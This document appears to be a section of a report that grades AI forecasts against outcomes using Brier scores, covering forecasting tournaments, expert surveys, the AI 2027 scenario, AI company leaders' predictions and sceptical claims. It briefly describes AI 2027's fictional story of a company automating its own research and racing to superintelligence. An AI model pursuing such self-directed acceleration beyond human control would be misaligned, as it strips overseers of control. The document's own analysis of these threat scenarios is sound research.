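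Viral accounts appear faster than official forecasts but are not always more current. Shumer's essay gave an outdated figure for the time horizon of early 2025, and nobody checked it before the essay had tens of millions of views. More people check official documents. CBO's January forecast names the people who prepared, reviewed and fact-checked it, and acknowledges its outside advisers. CBO also publishes evaluations of its own accuracy, as part of a programme described in its yearly transparency report (CBO, 2026). In March it reposted the February outlook with a list of corrections. That month its director, Phillip Swagel, testified to a Senate subcommittee. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* contains the agency's replies to written questions from a Republican and a Democratic senator, whereas nobody can make an account on X, named or anonymous, answer for its claims.

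The defence is much weaker for the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues state that their paper does not represent the OECD's official views, so the organisation need not defend it. More importantly, scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated progress can't turn out wrong. The wide range is justified, since the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about as widely. But an organisation could still give each of its scenarios a probability, which people could check in 2030. CBO does this for economic growth every year.

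Even CBO's forecast of AI's effect is hard to check. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall within a range 3.4 points wide, and its allowance for AI is 0.1 points. If growth comes in half a point above the forecast, tax cuts, tariffs or data centre construction could each explain the difference, whether the AI figure was right, too high or too low.

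## Which sources have been accurate so far

CBO's allowance for AI is too small to check against a single year of growth. But many other claims about AI came with dates that have now passed, so they can be used to compare alarming, calm and dismissive sources by the same standard.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date and a test before anyone can score it. Someone who predicts that "AI will transform mathematics" can claim success at any time. Anyone can check the forecast that "an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025", because this contest for school pupils takes place every summer and its organisers set a score for each medal.

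If the forecaster also gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was:

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that would have done better to toss a coin.

The formula rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is

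q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating to get attention makes the expected score worse, and so does hedging to look careful.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that one of the systems, from Google DeepMind, scored 35 points out of 42. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is therefore (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84.

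If no system had reached the standard in time, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and both groups would have looked excellent. A single question is a poor basis for judging anyone, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen and it takes many forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

### The 2022 tournament's other AI questions

Three more of the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks can now be scored. MATH consists of competition problems for school pupils, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The Brier scores below simplify each result to a yes-or-no event.

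| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

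Both groups did much worse than a coin toss on every question. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a general speed-up in AI would raise all four results, so the misses are probably closer to one large mistake about the pace of progress than to four separate ones.

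The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Assuming little change usually works because most unlikely events don't happen and many quantities move slowly, but it failed for AI, which was moving fast.

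Participants in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website.

### Surveys and panels of experts

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record on dates. Grace's first survey, in 2016, asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found it hard to call the researchers' answers anything but "just right".

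Researchers who answered the mid-2022 survey did worse. They expected AI to need years before it could write an essay for a high-school history class or answer easily googled questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Even a perfectly calibrated group should see about half of its milestones arrive before its median dates, so the problem is the size of the error, which was years for tasks that were only months away.

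The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but also underestimated progress here, giving such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027. If the solution holds, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, about the same as the experts' on the Olympiad.

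Few of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions have resolved so far. Todd is a member and has compared some of the panel's forecasts with results:

- **FrontierMath**, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems: Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro**, a test of competitive programming: Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, and AI reached 53% a year before that date.
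- **Use at work:** most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- **Revenue:** superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. They were already earning $100 billion a year in July.

In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median and close to the other two.

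These misses are all in the same direction, but they are not a random sample. Todd picked the period and the questions, and founded 80,000 Hours, which has urged people to take fast AI progress seriously. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Alarmed forecasters in 2025

Forecasts that worried people recorded in advance are a better test of alarm. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through X and the site's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

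| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
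| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but they guessed too high on software repairs and too low on hacking. They predicted about half the actual revenue. Their only large overestimate was of how much the public would worry about AI.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting by themselves, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as guessing 50% each time, and most of the error comes from the weapons forecast. Many forecasters had doubted that a chatbot could give meaningful help to people with little training.

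Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next twelve months no more accurately than those who expected them later.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known alarming forecast of 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story about how a fictional company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, depending on whether the companies race on or slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecaster who thinks AGI might also take decades will have a median later than the most likely year. Readers who knew only the title would have thought the forecast was firmer than it was.

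*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the first nine months of the scenario and was written by its publisher, the AI Futures Project. It measures the pace of events relative to the scenario, so an event predicted for 13 months after publication that took 20 months would have a pace of 13/20, or 65%. The overall pace for numerical predictions was also roughly 65%, and the project judged that most of the other predictions were on time. The best score on software repair in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

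The 65% depends on how the project averaged the 15 predictions with numbers. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the project first grouped the predictions into categories to keep that subject from dominating. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's choice seems reasonable, and it was less flattering to the project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%.

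Outside graders have reached a wide range of verdicts:

- *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from the autumn after publication, put progress about one month behind the scenario. One month in six is a pace of about 83%, so this differs less from 65% than it seems to.
- The *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions and finds most of those about capability behind schedule, but not those about safety, security and government.
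- FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found "an unnerving number of parallels" after one year. FutureSearch had helped with the original timeline and was its most conservative contributor. It moved its date for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031.
- Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than 100 times.

Naam's figure comes from work inside two companies. At 80% success, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. But *AI 2027* forecast performance on tasks like METR's, which, as Naam acknowledges, take people with little background much longer than they would take an expert inside the company. A fair score of the forecast would use those tasks, so Naam's numbers are better evidence that METR's scale is a poor guide to daily work than that *AI 2027* got the scale wrong.

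The scenario also looks too fast on METR's scale, though by much less. According to the project's early-2026 report, the scenario implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks for the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that the best models had a 50% time horizon of about one working week, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. The forecast was therefore at least three times too high, which at the current doubling time means at least six months too early.

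On another measure the scenario now looks too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, their own models had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, the Brier score for that forecast is above 0.92, and the people best known for expecting fast progress had considered this speed-up very unlikely. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

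After publication, the group pushed back its dates for superhuman programmers during 2025, when progress seemed slower than expected, then brought them forward in April 2026. In November all the contributors to the update expected AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the person, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts have dates and probabilities, so it will be possible to score them in a little over a year.

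### What the heads of AI companies predicted

In March 2025 Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the forecast in *Fortune* the same week, but a picture caption had him saying that AI "will" be writing all code in a year, which left out the uncertainty in his twelve-month forecast.

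Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong for programming as a whole. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast after six months, it gave an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably took the forecast to mean code at Anthropic, and concluded in the seventh month that it was probably wrong even there.

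Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public states that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. By the company's own figures, the forecast therefore came true at one company, between one month and one year late.

The meaning of the 90% is unclear. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or reveal how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also sells a programming tool, so the figure serves as advertising too. In *Dario Amodei*, a forum discussion of the forecast, one participant called it false "in the relevant sense" because lines of code don't measure anything important, and another replied that Amodei had probably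 meant lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and says that an eightfold rise in lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Scoring Amodei shows how much depends on the deadline. Suppose that "expects" meant an 80% chance, and that a sceptic gave 10%.

| Claim | Happened? | Amodei (80%) | Sceptic (10%) |
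|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | No | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The sceptic was clearly more accurate than Amodei about the claim he made, but not about the weaker one, where Amodei was clearly closer. Someone choosing a career in programming in March 2025 would have been better prepared by believing Amodei's forecast and adding a year than by dismissing it. Todd suggests a similar rule for company leaders in general, because what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

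AI Forecast Ledger counts two predictions for 2025 as misses: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly refute it by mid-2027, but found it unclear what probability Anthropic gave the forecast, since some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50% and others didn't.

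Companies also make claims about the present, which anyone with access can check immediately. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and limited the model to about 40 organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The alarm was partly justified, but the most quoted number, the thousands of flaws, is about finding them, where Epoch AI could not confirm the gain.

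### Dismissive claims

The same rule applies to people who played down AI progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few to predict that AI would soon succeed in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus gave no probability, but "fantasy" can hardly mean more than 5%, which would give him a Brier score of at least 0.90.

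In August 2025 many commentators found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing and concluded that progress was stalling. Cal Newport raised the same possibility that month in a *New Yorker* article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Progress had not stalled, and it soon sped up. Fifteen months later the best models' time horizon was about 17 times as long as GPT-5's.

Some evidence at the time did point towards a slowdown. Scores on software repair were below most forecasts, and even the *AI 2027* forecasters were moving their dates back that year. The narrower sceptical claim that benchmark gains would carry over slowly to ordinary work has held up better. Its evidence includes Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes, and the November trial in which no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

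The most repeated dismissive claim about AI in 2025 was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at MIT, and its weak point is how the report measured return. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public announcements, and looked for a measurable effect on profit. About 5% of organisations had put a specially built AI tool into full use, but only about 20% had run a pilot, so on those figures about a quarter of the pilots succeeded. News reports that "95% of AI pilots fail" counted organisations that had never run a pilot as failures.

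Later evidence on the 95% is mixed. AI companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026, and businesses don't usually increase spending that fast on something they consider useless. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, and the national productivity figures still show no clear effect. The report's evidence for its headline number was weak, but its broader message, that most firms were not yet earning much from AI, may well have been right for 2025.

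### Official projections

Official forecasts have almost no track record on AI. The newest ten-year job projections can be checked against only a few months of results, and the scenarios don't include probabilities that could be scored for accuracy.

The official view that AI would change the economy slowly has been right so far. That is a modest success, because nearly every other group of forecasters expected the same, including the alarmed ones. A forecast of gradual change will also look accurate until a sudden change happens.

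### Catastrophe claims

No forecast of an AI catastrophe has reached its date yet. Insiders' dates extend to 2030 and beyond, and the six-month period in which Paul Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster ends in May 2027. For now, the best anyone can do is check whether people who forecast the near term well also agree with one another about the long-term danger.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about existential risk, especially from AI, and four months of discussion with incentives to share their best arguments hardly moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The specialists' forecasts of AI benchmarks proved less wrong, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals across all 38 resolved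 questions and found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Predicting how fast a benchmark score will rise is also a different skill from predicting whether people can control later AI systems.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question would be 0.98, slightly worse than their 0.95 on the Olympiad, but that would not settle the question of extinction.

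### How the choice of forecasts sets the score

Scorecards for AI forecasts give very different impressions of how reliable forecasters are. AI Forecast Ledger records the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three of the main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

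None of these rates measures how reliable AI forecasters are in general. Predictions often get attention because they are extreme, so a list of prominent ones will contain many misses. One of the Ledger's misses, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, shows that people have overestimated AI before. A list covering 2016 to 2021 might have shown that insiders exaggerate. Todd's list shows the opposite, but it covers the last 18 months, when progress was unusually fast.

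Simple hit rates also reward easy predictions, and they treat a forecast that came true a month late the same as one that never will. Forecasters can avoid the second problem by giving a probability for each of several dates, as the surveys of AI researchers ask people to do. Todd's forecasts with ranges could be judged more fairly than with a yes or no. Three results fell inside the range, and two were far above it.

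Hindsight makes loose predictions look better than they were. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch treats this as a parallel because in both cases the authorities treated concern for safety as disloyalty. But nobody who read the scenario in 2025 would have predicted that event from it, and FutureSearch says that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right. Scoring would be fairer if the grader wrote down what counts as a hit before looking at the news.

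Dismissive writers benefit from vagueness at least as much as alarming ones do. The claim "AI is overhyped" has no date or test, so a person can repeat it after every missed forecast without being scored as wrong. The alarmed forecasters in these comparisons have worse-looking records partly because they agreed to have their forecasts scored.

The table below shows how accurate each type of source has been. "No evidence" means that no prediction from that type of source has reached its target date, or that nobody has scored the ones that have.

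| Source | Capability claims | Impact claims | Catastrophe claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person accounts | Shumer's trend for time horizons right so far; "near perfectly" in six months wrong | No evidence (job forecasts run to about 2030) | No evidence |
| Heads of AI companies | Often right in direction and months late; some clear misses | One graded miss: agents joining the workforce in 2025 | No evidence |
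| *AI 2027* | 65–90% of the predicted pace; too fast on time horizons, possibly too slow on AI's speed-up of research | Revenue about as high as predicted, or higher | No evidence |
| Alarmed forecasters for 2025 | Close on most benchmarks, too low on hacking | Revenue far too low, public concern too high | No evidence |
| AI researchers and expert panels | Good in 2016, too slow since 2022, worst on mathematics | Right that growth and employment would change little by now | No evidence |
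| Superforecasters | Slower than the experts in the 2022 tournament | Revenue too low; right on growth and employment so far | No evidence |
| Official forecasts | No evidence (scenarios carry no probabilities) | No evidence (projections run to 2035 and 2036) | No evidence |
| News reports | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Dismissive accounts | Wrong about a stall and about mathematics; better on reliability in ordinary work | 95% figure poorly supported; little effect on national productivity so far | No evidence |
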